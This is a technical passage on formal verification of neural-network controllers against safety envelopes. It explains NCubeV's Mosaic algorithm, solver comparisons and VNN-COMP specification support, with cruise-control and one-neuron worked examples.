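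Teuber and colleagues prove a slightly more general version in which $\zeta_s$ doesn't have to be inductive, as long as it contains every state the envelope's system can reach from the starting condition. Such a set is usually an inductive invariant, since the safety proof in KeYmaera X already needs one.

### Which networks the theorem covers

The proof assumes almost nothing about the network except that a formula can describe its input-output relation. Teuber and colleagues state it for feed-forward networks whose activation functions are piecewise Noetherian. Such a function may have several pieces with different formulas, each of which must be a Noetherian function.

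A function is Noetherian if it is a polynomial in the functions of a finite chain, and the derivative of each function in the chain is again a polynomial in the input and the functions of that chain. The functions must also be real analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes them around every point. The sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ qualifies with a chain of length one, because

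$$\sigma' = \sigma\,(1 - \sigma).$$

The hyperbolic tangent is $2\sigma(2x) - 1$, so it qualifies too. GELU, an activation function common in language models, is $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Its chain is $\Phi, d$, where $d$ is the density of that distribution, $\Phi' = d$ and $d' = -x\,d$.

| Activation functions | Examples | Can an algorithm always answer the query? |
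|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, x)$ | yes |
| Piecewise linear | LeakyReLU, HardTanh, max pooling | yes |
| Piecewise polynomial | $x^2$ | yes |
| Piecewise Noetherian | sigmoid, tanh, arctan, GELU, softmax | no guarantee |

Each class in the table contains the ones above it. The third column assumes that the invariant and the monitor are polynomial, as the theorem requires. If the network is also piecewise polynomial, the query is a formula of real arithmetic with addition and multiplication, and a decision procedure for such formulas has existed since Tarski's work in the mid-twentieth century. The theorem still holds for a sigmoid network, but it only helps if some sound verifier returns "unsatisfiable", and there may be safe networks for which none does.

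The "yes" entries are consistent with Schilling and Zimmermann's undecidability result for ReLU networks in a loop, because the query only checks whether the network obeys the envelope. This is easier than deciding whether the network will ever cause an accident, since a network can break the envelope's rules without ever causing one.

The plant's dynamics don't have to be polynomial or have an explicit solution. Differential dynamic logic can prove invariants for differential equations without closed-form solutions, and the verifier receives only the invariant and the monitor.

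### Limiting the range of inputs

Networks have seen only limited values in training, which is why Teuber and colleagues add ranges to the query. In the proof, a formula $R$ gives every variable a lower and an upper bound, and the contract becomes

$$\varphi \land R \;\rightarrow\; \big[\big(\mathit{ctrl};\;\mathit{plant};\;?R\big)^\ast\big]\,\psi.$$

This follows from the original contract without a new safety proof, because the extra test can only discard runs, and a statement that is true of all runs stays true when some are removed. $R$ is an invariant of the changed system because the test discards every run that violates it. The query can therefore use $\zeta_s \land R$ in place of $\zeta_s$.

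In the experiments, $R$ limits the gap to between 0 and 100. Suppose the ego car is 99 behind the front car, the gap is opening at 5, and the network outputs 0 at each decision. With decisions 0.1 seconds apart, the gap is 99.5 after one round, 100 after two and 100.5 after three. The test $?R$ then fails and the run no longer counts, even though the real car keeps driving.

A car this far behind can still be dangerous. Suppose it has fallen back to a gap of 250, where nobody has checked the network, and the network accelerates towards the front car at full strength. About 1.7 seconds later, the gap is back to 100 and the car is closing in at about 173. It would need a distance of 150 to stop, so a crash is now inevitable, even if the network passed the test on every state in the range.

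How much this matters depends on where a bound comes from. A speed limit set by what the car can physically do excludes only runs that could not happen. The limit of 100 on the gap has no physical basis, so a user who relies on the guarantee has to show separately that the car never falls that far back, or switch to another controller when it does. Even physical limits need checking. In the highway study, the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range. Prebet and colleagues were using a shield, a program that screens the network's commands during the simulation, and had to adjust its speed bounds because the shield would otherwise have switched off at those moments.

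Outputs can cause a similar problem. The cruise-control specification in the paper by Teuber and colleagues lists $-B \le a^+ \le A$ among its assumptions, next to the ranges for the gap and the velocity. Taken literally, the specification is satisfied by a network that outputs −150 just behind the front car, because it places no requirement on outputs outside the assumed range. If the car's software then clips −150 to −100, the car accelerates into a collision that the test didn't cover. The assumption is harmless if the network's output can't leave the range, for example because its last layer clips the output and the verifier analyses that layer too.

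### What a failed test means

When the verifier finds a counterexample, the theorem no longer applies, but the closed loop may still be safe. The reduction is therefore sound but not complete for closed-loop safety.

One possible reason is that the rejected command is harmless in practice. At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, the monitor rejects braking at 20 because after 0.1 seconds the car would be slightly too close to stop in time. If the hardware acts every 0.05 seconds, the gap at the next decision is 3.775 and the stopping distance is 2.88, so full braking can still prevent a collision. A harmless command can also be rejected because the envelope is stricter than the physics requires or the monitor is stricter than the envelope.

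It's also possible that the command would be dangerous but this network never gets into the state where it would give it. Take the toy car with the condition that it starts at $p \ge 1$, and this network:

$$v = -0.5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(p - 1) - 2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - p).$$

From any permitted start, the car halves its distance to the point $p = 1$ every second and never passes it. Below $p = 0.5$, the second neuron pushes the car towards the wall, and from $p = 0.2$ the car would crash within a second. With the usual envelope and the invariant $p > 0$, the verifier reports $p = 0.2$ as unsafe and the network fails, although the car is safe because it never reaches that state.

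The network passes if we replace the test $p + Tv > 0$ with the stricter $p + Tv \ge 1$. The new envelope preserves $p \ge 1$, so the verifier only has to check those states. There, $p + v$ equals $0.5p + 0.5$, which is at least 1. A stricter envelope can be easier to pass because it allows fewer states to be reached, and the network has to satisfy it only in those. So a permissive envelope isn't always the best choice for a particular network, even though it admits more networks overall.

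A counterexample is more serious for the cruise control, because its starting condition is the same as its invariant. Apart from states exactly on the edge, every counterexample is therefore a state in which the drive may begin. If the network gives a rejected command within the physical range there, and the next decision comes after the full 0.1 seconds, the model contains a collision, because this envelope is about as permissive as it can be. The incompleteness of the reduction hardly matters for this example, but it matters more when the invariant is much larger than the set of likely starting states, or when the envelope has to prepare for other vehicles that may behave badly.

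In the highway study, NCubeV returned 14,917 counterexample regions for the first network that Prebet and colleagues tested. Simulations started from inputs in these regions produced 538 crashes with the simulator's ordinary front-car driver, and 3,593 when the front car braked as hard as it could. The car controlled by the network could have avoided all 538 by braking. A region that produced no crash may still be unsafe, because a simulation tries one starting point and one behaviour of the front car, while the envelope has to cover them all. Even so, the number of regions alone is a poor estimate of how often a network would crash on the road.

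### What safety leaves out

A proof of safety carries over from the envelope to the network because the network's runs are only some of the envelope's. For the same reason, a proof of progress does not carry over. In *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements*, Platzer expresses safety as $[\alpha]\,\varphi$ and progress as $\langle\alpha\rangle\,\varphi$, which needs only one run that reaches the goal. The network may never take that run. For example, the toy car's envelope has runs that bring the car within 0.1 of the wall, but a network that always outputs 0 obeys the envelope and never moves the car.

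*Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020) works through a driving example in which one strategy must ensure both safety and progress. A car starts at rest and must reach a goal without passing it. Staying put is safe but never reaches the goal, while constant full acceleration reaches it but doesn't stop there. The proof uses an upper bound on speed for safety and a lower bound for progress, both depending on the car's position. It also requires at least $T/2$ between decisions, where $T$ is the maximum time allowed. The cruise-control model has no such minimum, which is fine for proving safety. Proving progress requires one, because otherwise every round could last zero seconds and the car would never reach the goal under any controller.

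The test also doesn't measure comfort. A network that alternates between full acceleration and full braking ten times a second passes as long as it keeps enough distance, even though the ride would be very uncomfortable. So the certificate is no evidence that the controller performs well.

The biggest gap is between the model and the real system. The theorem takes the contract as given, and a contract can be valid even if it describes the wrong physics. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, who work on automated driving, warn that modelling errors in differential dynamic logic can lead to a proof that a faulty controller is safe, and they analyse two such errors. A mistake in the software around the network can be enough to make a system unsafe despite the proof. If the network uses positive numbers for braking and the software treats them as acceleration, the car drives into the one in front even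 though every step of the proof still holds.

A similar problem arose in the highway study. In the written specification, the action "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator configuration used for the supplied networks, it instead lowered a target speed by one step. If a car was driving at 10 with a target of 20, "brake" would lower the target to 15, and the car would speed up to reach it. Prebet and colleagues had proved their envelope safe for the written specification, so the guarantee did not apply to those networks. They trained new ones whose actions set the acceleration directly.

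## Why can existing solvers and network verifiers not run the test?

Unlike the toy car's test, the cruise-control test multiplies variables with each other and nests "and" and "or" several levels deep. Verifiers could not handle either feature in 2024, when Teuber and colleagues published their method.

The products come from the physics. The stopping distance brings $v^2$ into the invariant, and the end-of-interval comparison needs the square of the new velocity, which for $T = 0.1$ is

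$$(v + 0.1a^+)^2 = v^2 + 0.2\,v a^+ + 0.01\,(a^+)^2.$$

The middle term multiplies one of the network's inputs by its output. The turning-point condition $v^2 \ge 2a^+p$ does the same with the other input.

The nesting arises because the envelope allows a choice between actions and sets conditions on each. The cruise control is a small case, but the queries for aircraft collision-avoidance networks have up to 112 distinct comparisons and up to nine levels of nesting.

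### The form that verifiers accept

Call a single comparison, such as $p > 0$, an atom. Let $z$ stand for the network's inputs and $x^+$ for its outputs. A query is normalized if it has the form

$$\bigwedge_j p_{1,j}(z) \;\land\; \bigvee_{i \ge 2} \bigwedge_j p_{i,j}(z, x^+),$$

where every $p_{i,j}$ is an atom. The first part is a list of conditions on the inputs, all of which must be true. The second part consists of one or more lists that describe forbidden behaviour, and a counterexample has to satisfy every condition in at least one of them. The query is linear if all its atoms are linear, and the first part then describes a single polytope of inputs.

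The verifiers available to Teuber and colleagues accepted only queries that were both normalized and linear. The toy car's query meets both conditions, with $p > 0$ as the input condition and $p + v \le 0$ as the only forbidden behaviour. The rules of the 2026 verification competition also allow an "or" between several input regions, but such a query is equivalent to several normalized queries.

Polynomial conditions don't fit this form because they have curved boundaries. With $B = 100$, the edge of the cruise control's invariant is the parabola $p = v^2/200$. A polytope drawn just inside the invariant leaves out states near the edge, where mistakes are most likely. For example, at $v = -25$ the invariant begins at $p = 3.125$, but the straight line between the edge points at $v = -20$ and $v = -30$ passes through $p = 3.25$. A polytope drawn just outside the invariant includes states from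 which the car can't stop in time.

### What it costs to remove the nesting

Nested formulas are easier to handle in principle, because the distributive law turns "A and (B or C)" into "(A and B) or (A and C)", but this expansion can produce too many conjunctions. In the cruise control, a command can fail the monitor's rule for full braking in two ways ($a^+$ is below or above $B$), the rule for zero acceleration in three, and the general rule in four. A counterexample has to fail all three rules, so the expansion gives $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ conjunctions. Some are contradictory, such as those that contain both $a^+ > B$ and $a^+ < -A$. Every further rule multiplies the number again, and 40 rules that can each fail in two ways would give about a trillion.

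DNNV, a framework that prepares specifications for network verifiers, uses this kind of expansion. It doesn't support nonlinear properties, so Teuber and colleagues couldn't run it on their queries and estimated the size of the expansion instead. They first added linear approximations of the polynomial atoms to each query. They then replaced every atom with a true-or-false variable, which left the query's Boolean skeleton, its "and"s and "or"s without the atoms' meanings. Finally, they used a model counter, a program that counts solutions without listing them, to count the ways to set the linear atoms that are compatible with the skeleton.

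| Query | Possible conjunctions | Left after arithmetic check | Queries from Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2,400 | 86 | 20 |
| Aircraft, last advisory "do not climb" | 117.5 million | 9,900 | 1,700 |
| Aircraft, last advisory "strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min" | 39.0 trillion | 66,700 | 19,000 |

The numbers in the first column are upper bounds on how many conjunctions an expansion would produce. For example, three settings of A and B make the formula "A or B" true, but an expansion needs only two conjunctions, A and B. DNNV's rewriting rules might therefore produce far fewer than 39 trillion conjunctions.

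Most of the 39 trillion conjunctions are also arithmetically contradictory. The skeleton treats $v < -50$ and $v > 50$ as unrelated variables, so the count includes settings in which both are true. A rewriting tool would have to generate these conjunctions and discard them, and only the remaining 66,700 would reach the network verifier. Mosaic, the algorithm inside NCubeV, sends the verifier 19,000 queries, about 3.5 times fewer. Most of the gap between 39 trillion and 19,000 therefore comes from contradictory conjunctions, which Mosaic avoids generating by making 78,500 calls to an arithmetic solver.

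The factor of 3.5 still matters because each call to the network verifier can be slow. Many verifiers compute which outputs are reachable from an input region and then compare them with the forbidden ones. If ten conjunctions share an input region, a plain expansion does the same computation ten times. Teuber and colleagues give an example with seven forbidden regions over three input ranges. An expansion makes seven calls, but three would be enough.

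### General arithmetic solvers

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers accept formulas with any nesting, and several also handle polynomials. One could therefore write the whole network and the query as one formula and give it to a solver. Teuber and colleagues tried this on two versions of a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 ReLU neurons. The first version was unsafe. They had retrained the second, and its query leaves out a small area close behind the front car, where a backup controller would brake. They gave each solver 12 hours.

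| Solver | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | out of memory | out of memory |
| dReal | timed out | timed out |
| cvc5 | timed out | timed out |
| MathSAT | timed out | timed out |
| Z3 | "unknown" after 510 s | "unknown" after 1,793 s |
| Z3++ | "unknown" after 2,550 s | "unknown" after 2,269 s |
| NCubeV | counterexample, 87 s | no counterexample, 124 s |

These are strong solvers. Z3++ and cvc5 took the first two places for this type of arithmetic in the 2023 SMT competition. Teuber and colleagues did not repeat the runs to measure how much the times vary, but this is unlikely to matter because one tool needs two minutes and the others give no answer.

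The formula is hard to solve because, as in $\kappa_g$ for the toy network, every neuron adds a helper variable and an "or" between its on and off cases. With 256 neurons, there are $2^{256}$ or about $10^{77}$ combinations of cases and at least 256 extra variables. The solver picks a case for some neurons, looks for a contradiction, and backtracks if it finds one. Contradictions tend to appear late because the sum in a fourth-layer neuron depends on all the neurons before it and can take many values until their cases are fixed.

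The polynomials then make each check expensive. A standard complete method for polynomial arithmetic is cylindrical algebraic decomposition, whose worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables. Let $M$ be the number of atoms in the query, $N$ the number of ReLU neurons and $I$ the number of inputs. Teuber and colleagues give these worst-case bounds:

$$\text{whole network in the formula: } O\big(2^{M + 2^{N+I}}\big), \qquad \text{NCubeV: } O\big(2^{M + N + 2^{I}}\big).$$

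For the cruise control, $N = 256$ and $I = 2$, so the exponent is $M + 2^{258}$ in the first bound and $M + 260$ in the second. Neither number predicts an actual running time. The bounds differ because every neuron adds a variable to the polynomial reasoning in the first, while only the two inputs count in the second. Once all 256 cases are fixed, every neuron's output is a linear function of $p$ and $v$, so the extra variables could be eliminated, but the formula contains nothing that would make a general solver fix the cases first.

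The case splits can keep a solver from finishing even without polynomials. In another test, Teuber and colleagues replaced the curved conditions with boxes, a technique that Genin and colleagues had used on a simplified aircraft controller. This left only linear arithmetic, but Z3 still hadn't finished checking the original network after 50 hours.

### What verifiers accept in 2026

The specification language can now express most of what the test needs. In VNN-LIB 2.0, which Roy and colleagues defined in 2026, "and" and "or" can nest to any depth, and products can combine any variables, including inputs with outputs. If a specification names the inputs p and v and the output a, the turning-point condition is `(>= (* v v) (* 2.0 a p))`. The language has no division and cannot put "not" in front of a formula, but neither is a serious restriction, because one can multiply both sides by a constant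 such as $2B$ and replace "not $x > y$" with $x \le y$.

It is less clear whether products are new in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues write that version 2.0 handles nonlinear operations, while Roy and colleagues write that it has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. Version 1.0 had no formal syntax, so in practice what was allowed depended on each tool's parser. The new standard defines what a query means, but a tool can read a query correctly and still fail to answer it.

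The yearly competition is moving in the same direction. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 30 benchmarks, including "adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026", which has one network and 50 specifications. This benchmark's time limit is 1.4 hours, or about 100 seconds per specification. A tool that did not support a construct in the new specification language could usually use a version 1.0 specification instead, but this benchmark has none. Five of the 13 tools listed it among their entries: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, n2v, vibecheck and SuperSimple. nnenum, the network verifier that NCubeV uses internally, did not.

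α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, has the best-documented support for nonlinear conditions. Its developers explain how to use it for control problems in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The tool works on computation graphs, which break a function into elementary steps such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs. The network is one part of the graph, and the user can attach further steps to it. For the end-of-interval comparison, the graph would compute

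$$F(p, v) = 200\,(p + 0.1v + 0.005a^+) - (v + 0.1a^+)^2, \qquad a^+ = N(p, v),$$

and the tool would try to prove $F > 0$ over a box, meaning a fixed range for each input.

It does this by replacing every nonlinear step with linear bounds. Take the product $a^+p$ with $p$ between 4 and 6 and $a^+$ between 40 and 60. One valid lower bound is

$$a^+p \;\ge\; 40p + 4a^+ - 160.$$

In the middle of the box, at $p = 5$ and $a^+ = 50$, this gives 240 instead of 250, and in the far corner it gives 320 instead of 360. Halving both ranges divides these errors by four. If the bound on $F$ is too loose, the tool splits the box, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. Li and colleagues say this scales much better than dReal, but they are describing their own tool, and Teuber and colleagues did not include α,β-CROWN in their comparison.

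So the claim that network verifiers can't take polynomial conditions on inputs and outputs is out of date. Several limits remain, though some are minor. The tool accepts only boxes as input regions, so the user has to move the invariant into the condition and prove "outside the invariant, or accepted by the monitor" over the whole box. This matters little for the cruise control, whose ranges for $p$ and $v$ already form a box.

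Nested conditions are more awkward. Li and colleagues rewrite them as clauses joined by "and", where each clause is an "or" of atoms. This is the earlier expansion with "and" and "or" swapped, because the query is the negation of the condition to prove. The cruise control's 24 conjunctions become 24 clauses, and a large aircraft query could again produce an enormous number. A user could avoid this by encoding "and" as a minimum and "or" as a maximum, since the tool supports both operations. An experiment would be needed to find out whether the bounds stay tight enough with a hundred or more atoms.

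A harder problem appears where a condition is only just true. For the toy car with the gentle network, the condition to prove is

$$p \le 0 \;\lor\; 0.5p > 0,$$

which is true for every $p$. Now consider the box from 0 to some small $\delta$. The tool needs one side of the "or" to be true on the entire box. The left side fails for every positive $p$, and the right side fails at $p = 0$. Splitting the box doesn't help, because one of the pieces always contains 0 and has the same problem. The tool carries on until its time budget runs out and then returns an inconclusive result. In the cruise control, the margin shrinks to zero along the entire edge of the invariant.

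The usual remedy is a tolerance. Li and colleagues use one millionth in their stability example. For the toy car, a proof with this tolerance would show only that $p + v > -0.000001$. This doesn't rule out the car touching the wall, so someone has to show separately that the difference is harmless.

The tool also stops at the first counterexample, which is enough to show that a network fails but not to find all the regions where it fails. Knowing those regions would be useful for retraining the network or deciding where a backup controller should take over.

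## How does NCubeV check a network against polynomial conditions?

NCubeV lets a linear verifier do most of the work and then corrects its answer. It surrounds every polynomial condition with straight-edged bounds and cuts the nested query into linear queries that existing verifiers accept. Because the bounds are a little too generous, the verifier also reports some inputs that are actually fine, and an exact arithmetic check removes them. The algorithm is called Mosaic:

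```
Mosaic(query p, ranges R, network g):
    p_o := Linearize(p, R)                            # stage 1
    for each pair (q_l, q_n) in Tiles(p_o):           # stage 2
        for each region (ι, ω) in Enum(g, q_l):       # stage 3
            if Filter(q_l ∧ q_n, ι, ω) finds an input:  # stage 4
                return "unsafe"
    return "safe"
```

Here $q_l$ is a linear query and $q_n$ contains the polynomial conditions that belong to that query. A region consists of a polytope of inputs $\iota$ and the linear function $\omega$ that the network computes on that polytope. A user who wants all unsafe regions, for instance to retrain the network, stores each one instead of stopping at the first.

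Teuber and colleagues wrote NCubeV in Julia. It uses nnenum to verify networks, PicoSAT to search for truth assignments, and Z3 to solve arithmetic constraints. The version used for their NeurIPS paper is archived as *samysweb/NCubeV* (2024).

A one-neuron network, invented for this explanation, is enough to follow all four stages:

$$g(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1), \qquad 0 \le z \le 4, \qquad \text{required: } g(z) \le z^2/4.$$

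A counterexample is an input $z$ between 0 and 4 for which the network's output $x^+$ is greater than $z^2/4$. There is none, but the margin is zero at $z = 2$, where $x^+$ and $z^2/4$ both equal 1.

### Stage 1: straight-edged bounds

For a polynomial atom $a$, such as $x^+ > z^2/4$, an over-approximation $\overline{a}$ is a linear condition that is true whenever $a$ is true. An under-approximation $\underline{a}$ is a linear condition that is true only when $a$ is true. Either may combine several linear conditions, and these relationships only have to hold within the ranges $R$.

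For the example, the curve $z^2/4$ lies above its tangents at the two ends of the range, which are $0$ and $2z - 4$. It lies below the straight line between its endpoints, which is $z$. This gives

$$\overline{a} \;\equiv\; x^+ > \max(0,\, 2z - 4), \qquad \underline{a} \;\equiv\; x^+ > z.$$

NCubeV doesn't replace the polynomial atoms with these bounds. It keeps the original query and adds the bounds as implications:

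$$p_o \;\equiv\; p \;\land\; \bigwedge_i \big((a_i \rightarrow \overline{a_i}) \land (\underline{a_i} \rightarrow a_i)\big).$$

Within the ranges, the added implications are always true, so at this point $p_o$ has exactly the same solutions as $p$. The implications add linear conditions that a linear verifier can use later.

The bounds can be crude without invalidating the result. Teuber and colleagues illustrate an under-approximation of the cruise control's invariant with two steps. A gap of 12.5 is enough for relative speeds up to 50, and a gap of 50 is enough for speeds between 50 and 100. At a speed of 60, the invariant requires a gap of only 18, so 50 is nearly three times as much as necessary. The implication is still true because a gap of 50 is sufficient.

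NCubeV computes the bounds with *OVERT* (2021), an algorithm for analysing closed loops over a limited time. OVERT replaces the plant's nonlinear motion with piecewise linear relations that contain it, so if the replacement has no counterexamples, the original has none either. NCubeV uses only the bounding step and applies it to the polynomials in the query. It could use any other method that gives valid bounds, such as the newer polyhedral enclosures that *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) uses for the same kind of analysis.

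OVERT's bounds contain maxima and minima, like $\max(0, 2z - 4)$ above, and these still have to become plain linear conditions. If the bound bends at a fixed value of one variable, NCubeV splits it there. In the example the bend is at $z = 2$, so the over-approximation becomes

$$(z \le 2 \,\land\, x^+ > 0) \;\lor\; (z > 2 \,\land\, x^+ > 2z - 4).$$

(In the tool, the two cases overlap by a small amount, so that it can treat bends that lie very close together as one.)

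A bend can also run diagonally through several variables. The cruise control's condition on the end of the interval contains $(v + 0.1a^+)^2$, for example, whose bounds bend along lines where $v + 0.1a^+$ is constant. In such cases, NCubeV replaces the maximum of two linear functions $f$ and $g$ with a single linear function that is never smaller. Let $D_f$ be the largest amount by which $f$ exceeds $g$ anywhere in the range, and $D_g$ the largest amount by which $g$ exceeds $f$. If both are positive, then

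$$\max(f, g) \;\le\; \frac{D_f\, f + D_g\, g + D_f D_g}{D_f + D_g}.$$

The bound is exact where $f$ exceeds $g$ the most and where $g$ exceeds $f$ the most, and is too high in between. If one function never exceeds the other, the maximum equals the other function and needs no bound.

Teuber and colleagues believe this closed form is new, but it is closely related to a familiar one. Since $\max(f, g) = g + \mathrm{ReLU}(f - g)$, the formula amounts to the linear upper bound that many network verifiers use for a ReLU neuron that could be either on or off.

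Suppose $u = v + 0.1a^+$ ranges from 0 to 4, and two chords bound $u^2$ from above: $2u$ up to $u = 2$, and $6u - 8$ beyond that. The maximum of the two is a good upper bound. Each function exceeds the other by at most 8, so the formula gives

$$\frac{8(6u - 8) + 8 \cdot 2u + 64}{16} = 4u.$$

That is the single chord from 0 to 4. The second chord therefore adds nothing, which is relevant to the run times.

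The paper's formula for the constant term has a factor $f(x_f) - g(x_g)$ that should be $f(x_f) - g(x_f)$, where $x_f$ is the point at which $f$ exceeds $g$ the most and $x_g$ is the point at which $g$ exceeds $f$ the most. With $f = u$, $g = -u$ and $u$ between −1 and 3, the printed version gives 2 at $u = 3$, where the maximum of $f$ and $g$ is 3, so it isn't an upper bound. The two equations from which Teuber and colleagues derive the formula are correct and give the version above.

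### Stage 2: one linear query per tile

The formula $p_o$ is still nested and still contains polynomials. Stage 2 divides the input space into regions that don't overlap and produces one normalized linear query for each. Teuber and colleagues call these regions azulejos, after the Portuguese ceramic tiles, and we call them tiles here.

```
Tiles(p_o):
    while some consistent truth assignment for p_o remains:
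        i   := its linear conditions on inputs alone
        O   := all consistent choices of the linear conditions
               that involve outputs, given i
        q_l := i ∧ (O_1 ∨ O_2 ∨ ...)
        q_n := the consistent choices of the polynomial
               conditions, given q_l, joined by "or"
        output (q_l, q_n)
        exclude i from the rest of the search
```

An assignment of truth values is consistent if it makes the formula true when every atom is treated as an independent yes-or-no variable, and if some actual numbers give the atoms those values. PicoSAT handles the first condition and Z3 the second. The two alternate, which eliminates impossible combinations early. If Z3 finds a contradiction, it can identify a small group of conditions that cause it, such as $v < -50$ together with $v > 50$, and the search then skips every other assignment containing that group.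 NCubeV also stores combinations already found to be possible.

In the one-neuron example, the only linear condition on the input besides the range is whether $z$ is above 2. This produces two tiles:

- $0 \le z \le 2$, with the forbidden behaviour $x^+ > 0$
- $2 < z \le 4$, with the forbidden behaviour $x^+ > 2z - 4$

The polynomial condition $x^+ > z^2/4$ is $q_n$ for both. The under-approximation $x^+ > z$ may be true or false in a counterexample, so it can be left out.

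This search is a variation on DPLL(T), the standard method inside SMT solvers. In DPLL(T), a search over truth values proposes a combination of conditions, and a second solver uses the meaning of those conditions to check whether they can all hold at once. If they can't, the search tries another combination. Using a network verifier as the second solver would be correct but wasteful, because the search would pass it each combination of input and output conditions separately, and the verifier would repeat work on the same inputs, as it does after a plain expansion.

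Mosaic avoids the repetition by choosing the input conditions first and then collecting all the cases forbidden under them. Each of the cruise control's 20 queries contains up to ten forbidden cases. Plain DPLL(T) is the special case in which every atom is labeled a linear input condition, so each tile contains exactly one combination.

Any two tiles differ on at least one input condition, so no input belongs to both. The printed proof assumes that every tile determines whether each linear input condition holds, but the definition it refers to allows a tile to leave some conditions undetermined. In that case, the tiles stay separate only because the search excludes inputs it has already covered. An overlap would slow the check but could not make the answer wrong, because each input would still be in at least one tile.

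### Why all tiles share the same bounds

NCubeV approximates the polynomials before dividing the input space into tiles, rather than approximating them separately in each tile. This order avoids checking the same inputs twice.

In the cruise control example, the exact condition allows zero acceleration at a closing speed of 25 if the gap is larger than 5.625. Suppose the linear bounds are the tangents to the stopping-distance curve at closing speeds of 20 and 30 and the straight line between those two points. These bounds place the limit at a speed of 25 between 5.5 and 5.75.

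If one tile covered the case where the condition is true and another the case where it is false, and the condition were approximated separately for each, the verifier would have to search all gaps above 5.5 for the first tile and all gaps up to 5.75 for the second. It would therefore explore the strip from 5.5 to 5.75 twice. With several polynomial conditions, an input that lies in the uncertain strips of $k$ of them can belong to $2^k$ searches.

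With shared bounds, the search treats "gap above 5.5" and "gap above 5.75" as ordinary linear conditions. The strip between the two bounds becomes a separate tile, which the verifier explores once, leaving the polynomial condition undecided until the exact check. The implications force the condition to be false below the strip and true above it, and the truth-value search needs no special instructions to apply them.

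### Stage 3: listing the counterexample regions

NCubeV then sends the linear queries to nnenum without their polynomial conditions. Omitting these conditions can only add solutions, so this step loses no real counterexamples.

NCubeV needs a list of regions that covers every solution of the linear query. It can't stop at the first input that breaks the property, as an ordinary verifier does, because that input may be spurious while a real violation exists elsewhere.

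nnenum can supply such a list because it tracks whole sets of inputs through the network. It uses star sets, for which *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) gives a compact definition. A star consists of a centre $c$, some direction vectors $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(m)}$ and a polytope $P$, and it represents the set

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_{j=1}^m \alpha_j v^{(j)} \;\Big|\; (\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m) \in P \,\Big\}.$$

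The weighted sums of a layer change only the star's centre and directions. Cutting the star along a flat boundary adds one linear constraint to $P$. The star is empty exactly when $P$ is, which linear programming can determine.

If a ReLU neuron's weighted sum can be either positive or negative within the star, nnenum can split the star into two parts, one with the neuron off and one with it on. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) calls this the exact version of the method. Approximating the neuron without splitting is faster but may include outputs that the network never produces.

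According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), nnenum combines several levels of abstraction without giving up completeness. A rough enclosure that contains no forbidden outputs can settle many cases at once, so only the rest need exact splitting. Rough enclosures can also need much less computation. A closed formula gives the maximum of a linear function over a zonotope, a simpler kind of set, whereas a general star requires a linear program.

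The exact splits produce the polytopes and linear functions that stage 4 needs. If the $\alpha_j$ are the network's inputs, then after the last layer $P$ is a polytope of inputs that share one on/off pattern, and the centre and directions give the linear function that the network computes on $P$.

For the first tile of the example, the weighted sum $z - 1$ ranges from −1 to 1, so nnenum has to split:

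- For $z \le 1$ the output is 0, which doesn't satisfy $x^+ > 0$.
- For $z \ge 1$ the output is $z - 1$, which is positive for every $z$ above 1.

In the second tile, the neuron is always on, and the output $z - 1$ exceeds $2z - 4$ when $z$ is below 3. Together, the tiles make all inputs between 1 and 3 look unsafe. That is half the input range, even though the network is safe.

NCubeV could replace nnenum with any complete linear verifier that returns a counterexample. The counterexample determines which neurons are on, and therefore the polytope of inputs with the same activation pattern. NCubeV could then exclude that polytope and call the verifier again, repeating until no counterexamples remain. This process ends because a ReLU network has finitely many activation patterns. Teuber and colleagues describe this option but used nnenum's built-in enumeration in their experiments. The general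 version would let Mosaic use faster verifiers as they appear.

### Stage 4: the exact check

For each region, Z3 looks for an input that satisfies the linear query, the polynomial conditions and the network's behaviour in that region:

$$q_l(z, x^+) \;\land\; q_n(z, x^+) \;\land\; z \in \iota \;\land\; x^+ = \omega(z).$$

If there is one, it is a real counterexample. If not, the whole region is spurious.

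The last condition makes the check affordable. Since $\omega$ is a linear function of the inputs, one can substitute it for $x^+$ everywhere, which leaves the network's inputs as the only variables. Suppose a cruise-control network with 256 neurons reduces to $a^+ = 60 - 4p - 2v$ in some region. (The numbers are invented.) The turning-point condition $v^2 \ge 2a^+p$ then becomes

$$v^2 \ge 2\,(60 - 4p - 2v)\,p,$$

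a quadratic condition on $p$ and $v$. The same network with 10,000 neurons would lead to a formula of the same size. Z3 gave no answer when it had to handle the whole network at once, but here it never sees the neurons.

In the one-neuron example, both tiles lead to the same question. Is there an input between 1 and 3 with

$$z - 1 > \frac{z^2}{4}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad (z - 2)^2 < 0\,?$$

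A square is never negative, so both regions are spurious and NCubeV reports that the network is safe.

Now change the network slightly to $g(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.9)$. The linear stage flags the inputs between 0.9 and 3.1. The exact condition becomes

$$z - 0.9 > \frac{z^2}{4}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad (z - 2)^2 < 0.4,$$

which is true for inputs from about 1.37 to 2.63. These are real violations. At $z = 2$, for instance, the network outputs 1.1 where only 1 is allowed. The linear stage gave almost the same picture for both networks, and only the exact check could tell them apart.

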